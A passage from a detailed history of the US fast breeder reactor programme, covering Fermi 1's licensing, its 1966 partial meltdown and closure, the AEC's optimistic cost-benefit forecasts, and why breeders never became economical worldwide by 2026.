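The AEC's staff agreed with most of the committee's points but still recommended a permit. The company had amended its application on 11 July and promised many of the experiments the committee wanted. The staff accepted that the increase in scale was "of unprecedented magnitude" and that solutions might take longer than the company planned, but they believed engineers could solve the problems during construction. They saw a "negligible probability" that any remaining gaps in knowledge would make the reactor unsafe inside its containment building. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, told the commissioners that everyone agreed about the known problems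 and differed only in their optimism about solving them.

By then Strauss had made the decision look like a formality. On 28 June Clarence Cannon, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee and a supporter of public power, complained to him that private companies were making little progress. Strauss replied that Cisler's company had already spent $8 million of its own money and would break ground on 8 August, and that he had been invited to the ceremony and intended to go. The AEC had not yet decided on the permit, and the company had chosen the groundbreaking date more than a month before the safety committee met.

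The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the safety committee's conclusions at the same hearing, partly to argue for more research money. When the Joint Committee asked for the full letter, the AEC asked it to treat the contents as confidential internal advice. But Price had already given a copy to Cisler's company in mid-June. In October the AEC released the letter and admitted that its request for confidentiality had been a mistake.

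On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for the permit, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted for it, acknowledged that the AEC would ordinarily want to be satisfied about safety first, but he thought the chances of solving the problems were good and that waiting "might delay a very important program". His position was defensible, because the permit allowed the company to build the reactor but not to run it. McCullough told his committee afterwards that the AEC had not gone against its advice, and he called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution". The AEC issued the permit on 4 August, and the groundbreaking followed on 8 August as planned.

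Three trade unions with many members near Detroit and Toledo challenged the permit at the end of the month. Senator Anderson of the Joint Committee had suggested the challenge to Walter Reuther, the head of the autoworkers' union. Union officials were worried about safety, but some also wanted to embarrass Strauss and strengthen the case for public power. In June 1960 an appeals court ruled two to one that the permit was illegal, because the AEC had not properly found that the reactor would be safe to operate. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling seven to two on 12 June 1961, holding that the AEC could wait to make its definitive judgement on safety until it considered an operating licence. In dissent, Justice William Douglas objected that by then the owners would have spent millions and "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The company obtained a stay that let it continue building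 during the appeal, so the lawsuit caused little of the delay that followed.

### The Navy gives up on sodium

While Cisler's company was preparing its site, the US Navy was having trouble with sodium-cooled reactors. Its first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, had a water-cooled reactor, but its second, Seawolf, used sodium. The steam generators leaked in both the submarine and a prototype reactor on land. Early in November 1956 Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, told the AEC that he would replace Seawolf's reactor with a water-cooled one, even though the submarine had not yet completed its first sea trials. Cochran and colleagues quote his view that sodium systems were "expensive to build, complex to operate", prone to long shutdowns after even minor faults, and slow to repair. Cisler's company began pouring concrete for Fermi 1 in December 1956.

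Rickover's opinion deserved weight because he had tried both coolants and had to deal with the breakdowns. It did not settle the matter for power stations, which have more room for repairs than a submarine does. His reactors were also not meant to breed, so he had no use for the main advantage of a fast reactor. In its 1960 report the Atomic Energy Commission called the basic behaviour of sodium "excellent", and it was right about corrosion and heat transfer. Rickover was more concerned with how long a reactor stayed out of service. That also matters a great deal to an electricity company, which has to pay the high cost of building a nuclear plant whether or not the plant runs.

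### Plan and outcome

Construction brought several of the surprises that Brooks had expected. In August 1959 sodium exploded at a test site and injured dozens of people. Tests showed that the fuel pins would last only about a third as long as the designers had predicted. Later, sodium reacted with the graphite shielding, and fixing this took 15 months and cost about $2.5 million. In its 1960 report, the AEC still expected the chain reaction to start that autumn, but it started almost three years later.

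| | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start of operation | 1959 or 1960 | First chain reaction in August 1963, first electricity for customers in August 1966 |
| Heat output | 300 megawatts at first, 430 at most | 200 megawatts, reached in October 1970 |
| Electrical capacity | 100 megawatts | 66 megawatts |
| Cost | About $43 million, plus $17 million for the turbine side | About $132 million by 1970 |
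| EBR-II, which was to supply experience | Running in 1959 | First chain reaction with sodium in November 1963, three months after Fermi 1's |

The company had planned on four years from its application. It took seven and a half to reach a chain reaction and ten and a half to deliver electricity.

The $132 million figure comes from John Fuller's *We Almost Lost Detroit*, a book hostile to the project, and may or may not include the turbine. The plant cost a little over twice its estimate if the turbine is included, and the reactor cost about three times its estimate if it isn't. General prices rose about 40% between 1956 and 1970, which accounts for part of the increase.

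### The accident of October 1966

The operators ran the reactor at very low power for more than two years and started to raise the power only in December 1965. In the summer of 1966, some of the fuel assemblies (bundles of pins in a metal case) grew hotter than expected. The staff could not find the cause, so they moved the assemblies to different places in the core and tried again.

On 5 October the operators were slowly raising the power again. *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico Fermi Reactor* (Tashimo, 1970) describes the warning signs. At 31 megawatts of heat, the control rods, which absorb neutrons, were further out of the core than normal, so something else was weakening the reaction. The sodium leaving several fuel assemblies was too hot, and a detector picked up a small amount of fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms. The operators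 shut the reactor down. Two of its 105 assemblies had partly melted, but no abnormal amount of radioactivity escaped from the plant, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi – Unit 1*.

Engineers spent many months removing fuel and draining sodium before they could look at the bottom of the reactor vessel. Through a periscope they saw what looked like a crushed beer can. It was one of several thin zirconium plates that the designers had attached to a metal cone below the core in 1959. If the core melted, the cone was supposed to spread the falling fuel so that it could not form a critical mass, and the zirconium was supposed to keep the fuel from burning through the vessel. The plate had broken off, and the flowing sodium had pressed it against the openings of nearby fuel assemblies. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, it blocked about 97% of the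 flow to the two assemblies that melted.

In 1956 the safety committee had asked for assurance that falling fuel could not form a critical mass. The designers added a cone to prevent this, but the cone's protective plates caused the meltdown. The plates were the sort of trivial detail that Brooks had written about. He was also right to be fairly confident about the known questions, since EBR-I's instability was not what stopped Fermi 1.

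However, a prototype might not have caught the fault, because the designers added the zirconium three years after Brooks wrote his letter. Only a prototype with the same late change would have revealed it. The radioactivity also stayed inside the plant, which is consistent with the AEC staff's forecast that the danger was negligible, though one accident at low power is weak evidence for it.

### Repair and closure

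The reactor stood idle for three years and nine months. Workers removed the remaining zirconium plates, and engineers installed an instrument to detect blockages sooner. In May 1970, when the plant was almost ready to restart, sodium leaked from a pipe and exploded, delaying the restart until July. Rickover had complained that minor faults in sodium systems led to long shutdowns. This shutdown, caused by a single loose plate, lasted longer than the owners had once expected construction to take.

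In 1971, its first full year after the repair, the plant generated 19.4 million kilowatt-hours. Cochran and colleagues calculate that this was 3.4% of what it could have produced by running at its full 66 megawatts all year. Even at a cent per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have been worth less than $200,000. The World Nuclear Association lists no output in any other year, although its records for the plant are patchy.

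Fermi 1 also bred very little plutonium. Its uranium blanket contained 6.5 kilograms of plutonium-239 when the company disposed of it in 1974 and 1975. At the planned 300 megawatts of heat and the breeding ratio of 1.19 that Finan had calculated, the reactor would have made about that much in two or three weeks.

By 1972 the first load of fuel was near the end of its permitted life, and the Power Reactor Development Company had to decide whether to buy another. It wanted to switch to oxide fuel, which tolerates more use than metal, and proposed a six-year programme to test it. The company closed the plant because it could not fully fund this programme, according to its report *Retirement of the Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1975). The members' interest, on which the finance chairman had relied in 1957, had run out. In August the AEC refused to extend the operating licence. The reactor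 ran for the last time in September, and in November the company decided to dismantle it, at a cost of about $6.9 million.

### Judging a developmental plant

Defenders of Fermi 1 argue that it was an experiment and that people should judge it by what it taught. This argument predates the plant's failure. In 1958 the plant's designers described it in Atomic Power Development Associates' *Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* as a "full-scale developmental fast breeder". They called breeders promising for the "eventual" production of electricity on a commercial basis, a much more cautious claim than that breeders would soon take over.

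The plant did teach engineers a good deal. Touran, a nuclear engineer who has worked on reactor design, points to thousands of pages of records on its design, construction and operation that engineers still use. In a short 2022 account of the accident, he concludes that fuel inlets should be hard to block, that nothing in the reactor should be able to break off, and that instruments should detect a blockage early. Kalinski (2011), in *Finding Aid for Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant Records, 1952-1975*, credits the project with laying the groundwork for later nuclear technology.

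A power company considering a breeder in the 1950s mainly needed to know what a large one would cost to run year after year, and Fermi 1 ran too little to show this. Engineers could have learned some of its lessons more cheaply from a smaller reactor. EBR-II, which Argonne built during the same years with about a fifth of Fermi 1's planned power, operated for 30 years, and Cochran and colleagues call it arguably the most successful American fast reactor. Given that record, Fermi 1 is weak evidence that breeders could not work. It is better evidence about its promoters' judgement, because they were wrong about the schedule, the cost and the reliability.

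Detroit Edison kept the turbine and arranged to run it on steam from an oil-fired boiler. The company chose a boiling-water reactor for Fermi 2, its next nuclear plant on the site.

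## The government's breeder forecasts, 1962 to 1974

In February 1960 the AEC declined to predict when a shortage of uranium-235 might make breeders vital. Nine years later it assumed the first commercial breeder would arrive in 1984 and calculated that breeders would save the country $9.1 billion. In between, Fermi 1 had started up years late, partly melted and shut down for repairs.

### The 1962 report to Kennedy

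Glenn Seaborg, the chemist President Kennedy had chosen to run the AEC, sent him a report on the future of nuclear power in November 1962. Kennedy had asked for it in March, but Holl and colleagues report that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted the president's backing for reactors, and that Seaborg drafted the letter of request with help from the Bureau of the Budget.

In his covering letter to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), Seaborg wrote that the commission had probably concentrated on short-term objectives for too long. Only breeders would "really solve the problem of adequate energy supply for future generations". The commission expected the country to use up its cheap fossil fuels within 100 years and the rest within 200. It hoped to build three breeders over the next twelve years, and three reactors of other types that would use uranium more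 efficiently than light-water reactors.

The report's short-term forecasts for nuclear power of all kinds were fairly accurate. According to Buck, one of Holl's co-authors, the AEC projected 5 gigawatts of capacity by 1970 and 40 by 1980, and the country had about 7 and 52. Both forecasts were too low, even though the AEC had an obvious interest in high numbers. Its longer-term forecast was much less accurate. The AEC suggested that nuclear plants could generate up to two-thirds of the country's electricity by 2000, though it cautioned that this was optimistic, and the actual share was about a fifth.

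Kennedy did not endorse the report. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, objected that the AEC had not considered nuclear power as part of the country's energy supply as a whole. Seaborg had partly conceded this in his letter, writing that the AEC had not tried to estimate how far research might improve other energy sources. Philip Sporn, an influential electricity executive, thought the AEC treated breeders as more urgent than they were.

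The forecast for 1980 was too low because light-water reactors suddenly began to sell. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a 515-megawatt plant from General Electric, which agreed to build all of it for a price that could rise only with inflation. The utility expected the plant to be cheaper than a conventional one within five years of starting up. Over the next four years, utilities ordered 75 nuclear plants totaling more than 45 gigawatts. *Nuclear Reactions*, an article in *Resources*, the magazine of the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, called the orders of 1966 the "coming of age of nuclear power". It reported that utilities had announced more than 17 gigawatts of new plants by the end of that September, compared with 5.5 in all of 1965.

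These orders made the breeder harder to sell, since it would now have to beat a reactor that utilities were already buying. But the Atomic Energy Commission's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program* (1969) argued that the orders had given the breeder "a sense of urgency which had been lacking", because so many light-water reactors would need a lot of uranium and would make a lot of plutonium that breeders could use best.

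### From a long-range goal to a date

In November 1964 the AEC put Milton Shaw, who had worked for Rickover on naval reactors, in charge of reactor development. A year later, at Shaw's urging, it made the sodium-cooled fast breeder its highest-priority reactor project. It confirmed the choice in a supplement to the 1962 report early in 1967, a few months after Fermi 1's fuel melted. The supplement gave fast breeders a potential doubling time of 8 to 10 years, just short enough to keep up with electricity demand.

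Argonne wrote a ten-volume plan for the programme in 1968. According to the 2009 history by Cochran and colleagues, the AEC wanted a competitive breeder industry that could support itself, not just a working reactor, and an economic commercial-scale plant by the mid-1980s. The Fermi 1 breeder ran at 3.4% of its capacity in 1971. In June of that year, President Nixon told Congress that the fast breeder was "our best hope today" for meeting the growing demand for clean, economical energy, and committed the government to completing a demonstration by 1980.

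The AEC does not seem to have counted Fermi 1 as evidence against the breeder. In the 1969 study, it described Fermi 1 and EBR-II as the culmination of work "demonstrating the physics and safety" of fast reactors, and it left the accident out of its history of the programme. It blamed the breeder's slow progress on scattered effort, a lack of interest from industry and the belief that uranium was plentiful.

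Meanwhile, the government's forecasts for nuclear power as a whole grew enormously. Several of the figures below come from a list compiled by four critics of the breeder in *Proliferation Resistant Nuclear Power Technologies* (Cochran, Train and colleagues, 1977).

| AEC forecast of US nuclear capacity | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 gigawatts by 1970 | 1962 | About 7 |
| 40 gigawatts by 1980 | 1962 | About 52 |
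| 300 gigawatts by 1985 | 1971 | About 79 |
| 1,200 gigawatts by 2000 | 1972 | About 98 |
| 1,090 gigawatts by 2000 | 1974 | About 98 |
| About 2,000 gigawatts by 2008 | 1974 | About 100 |

How far ahead the AEC was forecasting does not fully explain its errors. Its 1962 forecast for 1980, made 18 years ahead, was 23% too low, while its 1971 forecast for 1985, made 14 years ahead, was almost four times too high. The AEC had the same interest in nuclear power both times, but its recent experience had changed. Reactor orders had poured in, and people had used more electricity in 1968 and 1969 than it had predicted. The AEC had some reason to raise its forecasts after finding them too low, but it raised them as if the boom would last for decades.

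### How the AEC valued the breeder

The AEC released studies in 1969, 1972 and 1974 of what breeders would be worth. The first used a computer model, developed largely at Pacific Northwest Laboratory, to find the cheapest way to meet the country's electricity demand from 1970 to 2020. The analysts ran the model with and without breeders and counted the difference in total cost as the breeder's benefit.

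In the case the AEC thought most probable, the projected savings were $207 billion. Because later savings are worth less, the analysts discounted them by 7% for each year after 1970, which reduced the total to $9.1 billion. That was 3.6 times the discounted cost of the government's research, $2.5 billion, which excluded any development spending by utilities and manufacturers.

All 36 cases in the study assumed that the research would succeed, but at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.6, the programme was worth its cost if it had more than a 28% chance of success (1 divided by 3.6). Someone who doubted that the breeder would succeed could still have supported the research, provided that the other inputs were about right.

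Electricity demand was the least accurate of the AEC's inputs. The AEC expected electricity use to grow by an average of 6.3% a year for half a century, a little less than the historical 7%. It forecast total national generating capacity of 523 gigawatts in 1980, about 10% too low, and about 1,600 gigawatts in 2000, about twice the actual figure. The analysts also tested slower growth, but the lowest rate in their 36 cases was 4.8% a year, and actual growth averaged about 2%.

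Uranium oxide then sold for about $8 a pound. In the main case, the price climbed in steps to $50 as the country used up its better ore. By the AEC's figures, this increase would add $10.3 billion to the cost of electricity without breeders and $3.5 billion with them. The $6.8 billion difference made up three-quarters of the breeder's benefit. If uranium had stayed at $8, a breeder introduced in 1984 would have produced a benefit of $2.3 billion, slightly less than the government's research cost.

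But smaller errors about uranium hardly mattered. A price schedule halfway between the two gave slightly more benefit than the steep one. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Updated (1970) Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program* (1972), a more optimistic estimate of reserves lowered the benefit by only $1.4 billion, out of a new total of $21.5 billion.

The new total was more than double the old one. Higher demand forecasts accounted for $6.7 billion of the increase, and most of the rest came from more expensive fossil fuel, higher construction costs and changes to the computer program.

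The cost of building a breeder mattered far more than the uranium estimate. The AEC assumed that breeders would cost no more to build than light-water reactors within 15 years of their introduction. In 1972 it calculated that a premium of just 10% over other nuclear plants would cut the benefit from $21.5 billion to $10.6 billion. It added that equipment to remove sulphur dioxide might more than compensate by raising the cost of coal plants. But that equipment would not raise the cost of light-water reactors, the breeder's closest competitor.

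There was already evidence that breeders would carry a cost premium. Fermi 1 had cost two or three times its estimate. In September 1972 the AEC told Congress that its demonstration breeder, on the Clinch River in Tennessee, would cost $699 million, and by 1974 the estimate had risen to $1.7 billion.

The introduction date was another weak point. The 1969 study assumed that utilities could add four large breeders a year in 1984 and 1985, eight a year in the next two years and 16 a year in the two after that, for a total of 56, each about 15 times as powerful as Fermi 1. By January 1972, less than three years after that study, the date had slipped to 1986. The AEC estimated that each further year of delay would cost the country about $2 billion, and used this to argue for moving quickly. But a programme that had lost two years in three would probably lose more, so the estimate was equally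 a reason to expect a smaller benefit. By the time of GAO's *Considerations for Commercializing the Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor* (1976), the mid-1980s had become the date when the government might be able to judge whether widespread use of breeders was acceptable.

Finally, the result depended on the discount rate, because much of the benefit came late in the 50 years. A saving of $100 fifty years ahead is worth $3.39 now at 7% and 85 cents at 10%. The benefit of the 1984 breeder was 7.8 times its cost at 5%, 3.6 times at 7% and 0.2 times at 12.5%. The AEC used a rate of 7%, based on what private utilities paid for their capital in 1967. It acknowledged in 1969 that the same method now gave 7.92%, but it kept the old figure to finish the study on schedule. It also acknowledged that some economists preferred a pre-tax rate, which would have been higher still.

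Some assumptions worked against the breeder. The first study gave it little credit for plants that would still be running after 2020, and assumed that a rival gas-cooled reactor would succeed and take some of its market. Shaw, who signed the prefaces to the first two studies, warned readers in 1972 against treating such calculations as "absolute forecasts". In the same preface he wrote that the 1969 study had contributed "in a major way" to the consensus in favour of the breeder.

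The third study came out in 1974 with a draft environmental statement, after a federal appeals court had ruled that the AEC must assess the breeder programme as a whole. The AEC now projected about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity for 2008. That much capacity would have produced about four times as much electricity as the whole country used in 2008. The AEC believed that American uranium could sustain less than 1,000 gigawatts of light-water reactors, so breeders would have to supply the rest. Actual nuclear capacity in 2008 was about 100 gigawatts, so breeders were not needed to fill a gap.

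### The uranium price a breeder needed

A much simpler calculation gives a check on all this. A breeder that costs more to build than a light-water reactor has to earn back the difference by saving uranium. It breaks even when

uranium price = extra capital charge per kilowatt per year ÷ uranium saved per kilowatt per year

The capital charge is what the owner pays each year in interest, profit, tax and repayment on the cost of construction. In their 1977 report, Cochran and colleagues put the cost of a light-water reactor at $750 per kilowatt and the yearly charge at 15% of that. They estimated that a one-gigawatt reactor used 167 tons of uranium oxide a year, or a third of a pound per kilowatt. A breeder saves nearly all of this uranium oxide.

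If the breeder costs 25% more to build, the extra $187.50 per kilowatt adds $28 a year in capital charges. Dividing that by a third of a pound gives a break-even price of about $84 a pound. A 75% premium triples this to about $250.

In their history, Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel give lower figures for the same premiums, $60 and $180 a pound in 1976 dollars. They report these as $450 and $1,350 per kilogram of uranium metal in 2006 dollars. A yearly charge of just under 11% instead of 15% would explain the difference, so the result depends a good deal on how the owner finances the plant. The formula also leaves out the light-water reactor's enrichment costs and the breeder's reprocessing costs, which partly offset each other.

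The AEC expected that without breeders, the country would be paying $50 for uranium by 2020, the highest price in its schedule and about $70 in mid-1970s dollars. So if uranium became as scarce as the AEC feared, a breeder that cost 25% more to build would have roughly broken even about 35 years after its introduction. If it cost 75% more, it would have lost money even then. The government adopted this range of 25 to 75% for the extra cost in 1977, when the AEC no longer existed.

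### Promoters quoting promoters

The AEC backed up its 1969 study with an appendix of statements in favour of the breeder. Of the twelve speakers quoted, seven were the AEC's own commissioners or officials and three were congressmen. Shaw, one of the officials, had told a conference in 1966 that "the cost-benefits of the extensive R&D program are obvious", three years before his division published its calculation of them. The appendix also quoted Sporn, who had objected to the urgency of the 1962 report. In the quoted passage, he supported work on breeders but insisted that their economic performance mattered "every bit as seriously" as their ability to save fuel.

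A second appendix contained pledges from five reactor manufacturers, taken from their replies to an AEC invitation to seek contracts that would reimburse their costs. North American Rockwell promised to commit money and managers if the AEC's programme made progress and gave its demonstration plant "appropriate support". Westinghouse wrote that its programme could succeed only with active support from the AEC and the utilities. The AEC then cited the companies' commitments as a reason to continue its own programme. Manufacturers were spending a little over $20 million a year on breeders at the time, and utilities about $6 million. By the 1975 fiscal year the government was spending $481 million.

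Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, whom Cochran and colleagues list among the early critics of the AEC's growth projections, later described the same pattern in the sale of light-water reactors. Manufacturers published optimistic cost estimates, and utilities ordered reactors based on them. Officials cited the orders as proof that nuclear power was economic, and manufacturers could then cite the officials. Each group treated the others' confidence as evidence, though nobody had yet run enough large plants to know what they cost.

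Their account fits the breeder even better, because nobody had ordered one commercially. In 1970 the AEC, five manufacturers and some 50 utilities were in agreement, but they mostly shared a single opinion, and the AEC was paying for much of the work behind it. A congressman could have mistaken this for many independent opinions.

### The critics

Thomas Cochran began his critique of the breeder's economics at Resources for the Future and published it as a book in 1974. By then he had moved to the Natural Resources Defense Council, which he told Congress was an environmental law firm (Cochran, 1975, *Statement of Dr. Thomas B. Cochran Before the Joint Economic Committee*). The following year Mark Sharefkin, also of Resources for the Future, reviewed the main cost-benefit studies for the same committee. He found that their estimates of uranium supply left out major influences on future resources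 and had a built-in "pessimistic bias". He concluded that the country could delay the breeder, mainly because forecasts of demand had fallen. He also doubted that such studies could settle the matter. According to the abstract of the Joint Economic Committee's *Fast breeder reactor decision*, the choice might bring gains to people then living and major losses to later generations, and a cost-benefit calculation could not decide between them.

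In 1977 the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the AEC's reactor programme, set up a committee of 13 to review the breeder. Most of its members were known supporters of the breeder. Cochran and three other members dissented and wrote the report that contains the break-even inputs. They were not neutral either, because they thought preventing the spread of nuclear weapons should come before economics, and breeders would put large amounts of plutonium into commercial use. But readers can check their economic argument without sharing that view.

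The four began with demand. The agency's middle forecast had electricity use growing by 5% a year until 2000. When the four asked for the evidence, officials sent them to an industry report with a similar forecast, which was based on the assumption that the real price of electricity would fall by almost 40%. The four thought that the price would rise by at least 65% and that demand would grow by about 3% a year.

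The uranium figures show why the forecast of nuclear capacity mattered so much. A one-gigawatt light-water reactor would use about 5,250 tons of uranium oxide in its lifetime, and the official estimate of high-grade American resources was 3.7 million tons, enough for about 700 gigawatts. The AEC had forecast well over 1,000 gigawatts for 2000, which implied a shortage. But the government had since cut its forecast to about 350 gigawatts, which would use only half of the uranium.

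The breeder's supporters replied that half of the uranium might not exist, which was the opinion of five geologists on a National Academies panel. They also argued that slower growth would postpone the need for breeders by only about a decade, since they expected nuclear capacity to keep growing by 250 gigawatts every ten years after 2000. Together these arguments made a coherent case, because half of the uranium would sustain about 350 gigawatts and the shortage would therefore begin soon after 2000.

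Supporters could also point to the economist Alan Manne, whose model showed breeders would be very valuable. Manne assumed that Americans would use five times as much electricity by 2005 (use roughly doubled) and that a breeder would cost only 17% more than a light-water reactor. The dissenters called his projections "absurd" and noted that industry estimates of the extra cost ran from 25 to 60%.

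The dispute over geology turned out not to matter, because the country had only about 98 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. Even the geologists' lower estimate would have been enough for more than three times as much. The four dissenters had thought capacity was unlikely to exceed 250 gigawatts, so they too expected far more nuclear power than the country built.

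## Why breeders did not take over, 1974 to 2026

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had justified the plant that extracted the plutonium as preparation for breeders. The test made American officials look harder at what a breeder economy would involve. Every breeder depends on separated plutonium. International inspectors treat eight kilograms as enough for a first bomb, so the four tonnes in the example power station would be enough for about 500.

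In October 1976 President Ford said the United States should no longer regard reprocessing as inevitable. Six months later President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely and tried to cancel the demonstration breeder on the Clinch River in Tennessee.

### Clinch River

Congress kept funding the project for another six years. The cost estimate rose from $699 million in 1972 to over $4 billion by 1983, while inflation alone would have raised it to about $1.7 billion. Utilities had promised roughly $250 million and their contribution did not grow, so taxpayers covered the overruns and the utilities' share fell from over a third to about 6%.

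Clinch River was to produce 975 megawatts of heat, almost five times as much as Fermi 1 ever reached. Cochran and colleagues report that the AEC thought this jump too risky to attempt in one step, so it added a 400-megawatt test reactor, the Fast Flux Test Facility. Congress approved the facility in 1967 at an estimated $87.5 million, with full power due in early 1974. It began work as a test facility in 1982, a year before Clinch River ended, which was too late to help, just as EBR-II had come too late to help Fermi 1.

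President Reagan supported Clinch River, but on 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against giving it more money. In their history, Cochran and colleagues rank safety below two other reasons for the end of the American programme: the fear that plutonium would spread, and a growing conviction that breeders would not be needed, or able to compete, for decades.

Fear of plutonium explains Carter's decision better than it explains why breeders did not take over. Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing in 1981, but no company built a plant. By 1983, many of the Clinch River breeder project's opponents in Congress were conservatives who objected to the subsidy. France, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union never adopted Carter's policy, and none of them built a fleet of breeders either.

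### Uranium and electricity demand

Uranium turned out to be plentiful. In 1944 Philip Morrison had counted about 20,000 tons in sight worldwide. *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) lists about 5.5 million tons in known deposits minable for less than $130 a kilogram, about 80 years' supply at the 2007 rate of use. Twenty-seven governments expected exploration to find another 7.6 million tons at the same cost, and geological estimates put the undiscovered amount at 50 to 126 million tons.

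The table gives approximate market prices in 2006 dollars and the prices at which a breeder would have broken even. The two oldest market prices could be off by up to a fifth, depending on the price index. The break-even prices are higher than the earlier figures of $450 and $1,350 because they assume construction costs from around 2010 instead of the 1970s.

| | Uranium, dollars per kilogram (2006 dollars) |
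|---|---|
| 1969 | 100 |
| 1978, near the peak | 300 |
| 2000 | 20 |
| June 2007, peak | 340 |
| 2020 | 60 |
| January 2024, peak | 180 |
| Break-even for a breeder that costs 25% more to build | 560 |
| Break-even for a breeder that costs 75% more to build | 1,700 |

Even at its peak prices, uranium was too cheap to make breeders economical. In the main case of its 1969 study, the AEC projected that uranium would cost $50 a pound by 2020 without breeders. In the same 1969 dollars, the actual price in 2020 was about $5, less than the $8 utilities were paying when the AEC made the forecast.

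The forecasts helped cause the 1970s peak in uranium prices. According to Cochran and colleagues' 2010 report, the price rose because people expected an enormous expansion of nuclear power. Owners built up large stockpiles and sold them off over the following decades, and many mines closed. Later, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapon-grade uranium from surplus Cold War bombs and sold it to the United States, fast enough to fuel half of the country's reactors.

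The expected nuclear expansion did not happen, mainly because electricity demand slowed. American consumption had grown by about 7% a year for decades. Between 1973 and 2000 it grew by less than 3% a year, and utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors they had ordered. By 2010 the world had about a tenth of the nuclear capacity forecasters had projected in the early 1970s.

Slow growth and cheap uranium are hard to separate as causes, because a much larger fleet would have used up the best ore faster. If the United States had built the 1,200 gigawatts that the AEC once forecast for 2000, uranium would have cost more, though nobody can say how much.

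### The cost of building a breeder

The cost of construction is easier to isolate. In their 2010 report, Cochran and colleagues find that demonstration breeders typically cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as water-cooled reactors of similar size. First plants of any type are expensive, and building breeders in series would probably have narrowed the gap, but few people still argued that it could fall below 25%. For a new reactor at the time, 25% was about $1,000 per kilowatt. If the owner pays 10% a year on that sum and the plant runs at 90% of capacity, the extra cost per kilowatt-hour is

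$1,000 × 0.10 ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.90) = 1.3 cents

In return, the owner no longer has to buy uranium. At $130 a kilogram, uranium added only 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, about 5% of the total for a new light-water reactor. On these figures, even if reprocessing were free, uranium would have to cost about $560 a kilogram before the saving covered the extra construction cost. If the breeder cost 75% more to build, that break-even price would triple to about $1,700. These figures support the objection that the head of Cleveland Electric Illuminating had made to "too cheap to meter".

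Russia offers the best evidence for a smaller premium. The World Nuclear Association's *Fast Neutron Reactors*, an overview from the industry's trade body, puts the capital cost of the Russian BN-800 at 20% above that of Russia's standard large water-cooled reactor. That would lower the break-even price to about $450, still above any market price in the table. The association itself says that fast reactors are expensive to build and operate, and that they would be justified only if uranium prices were relatively high or nuclear waste needed to be destroyed.

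### Breeders in other countries

Several other governments paid for large breeders, all cooled with sodium. The table's last column gives each plant's lifetime capacity factor, which is its output as a share of what it would have produced at full power.

| Reactor | Electrical capacity | History | Capacity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dounreay PFR, Britain | 250 megawatts | Ran 1974 to 1994 | About a quarter |
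| BN-600, Russia | 600 megawatts | Running since 1980 | 76% |
| Superphénix, France | 1,240 megawatts | Started 1985, closed 1998 | About 7% |
| Kalkar, Germany | About 300 megawatts | Finished 1985, abandoned 1991 | Never ran |
| Monju, Japan | 280 megawatts | Started 1994, abandoned 2016 | Close to zero |
| BN-800, Russia | 885 megawatts | On the grid since 2015 | 67% |

The four plants outside Russia were meant to lead to larger commercial breeders, which nobody built. Dounreay's prototype had trouble with its steam generators, and in 1987 one leak broke about 40 tubes within seconds. The government stopped paying for the reactor in 1994.

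Superphénix was the largest breeder ever built. It had sodium leaks and long disputes over its licence, and in 1990 a roof collapsed under snow. Cochran and colleagues' 2010 report puts its total cost at about $14 billion in 2007 dollars. It generated roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour cost well over a dollar.

Monju had been connected to the grid for less than four months when sodium leaked and caught fire in December 1995. It stayed shut for more than 14 years, restarted in May 2010, and stopped again within months after a piece of refuelling equipment fell into the reactor vessel. In 1994 the Japanese government had postponed its date for commercial breeders to 2030, and in 2005 it postponed the date again, to 2050.

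Kalkar failed for political reasons. The state government refused to license the finished reactor, and the owners gave up after about 7 billion marks had been spent, without loading any fuel. A Dutch businessman bought the site and turned it into an amusement park. Because the reactor never ran, Kalkar is not evidence about whether sodium plants run well.

The BN-600 is the main evidence that breeders can run reliably. It too began badly, with leaking fuel and broken steam-generator tubes, as INSP's *Beloyarsk Operating History* records. But its designers had divided the steam generators into many small modules, so staff could isolate a leaking one and keep the reactor running. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Beloyarsk 3*, the reactor produced 56.5% of its maximum possible output in 1982, and since then its annual figure has fallen below 60% only once, in 1998. The newer BN-800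 has been less steady, ranging from 82% in 2020 to 43% in 2021, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Beloyarsk 4*.

So Rickover's complaint about long shutdowns was true of most of these plants, but sodium did not make such shutdowns unavoidable. A determined state operator achieved decent reliability with it, though a private utility might not have tolerated the early years.

The two Russian reactors owe little of their success to breeding. The BN-600 runs chiefly on enriched uranium, and its operators replaced the uranium blanket with steel for a plan to burn surplus weapons plutonium. The BN-800 has no breeding blanket and has been making less fissile material than it consumes. The clearest demonstration of breeding came from Phénix, a 250-megawatt French prototype that ran from 1973 to 2009. Its planned breeding ratio was 1.13, and the measured ratio was about 1.16. French plants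 reprocessed 25 tonnes of its fuel, and some of the plutonium went through the reactor several times.

### Breeders in 2026

At the end of 2025 the world had 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026 Full Document* (2026). The BN-600 and BN-800 supply 1.38 gigawatts to the grid, about 0.35% of that. Adding every Chinese and Indian fast reactor that has started up, including those not yet at full power, raises the share to about 0.6%. Counting only large reactors known to be producing more fissile material than they consume would bring the share close to zero.

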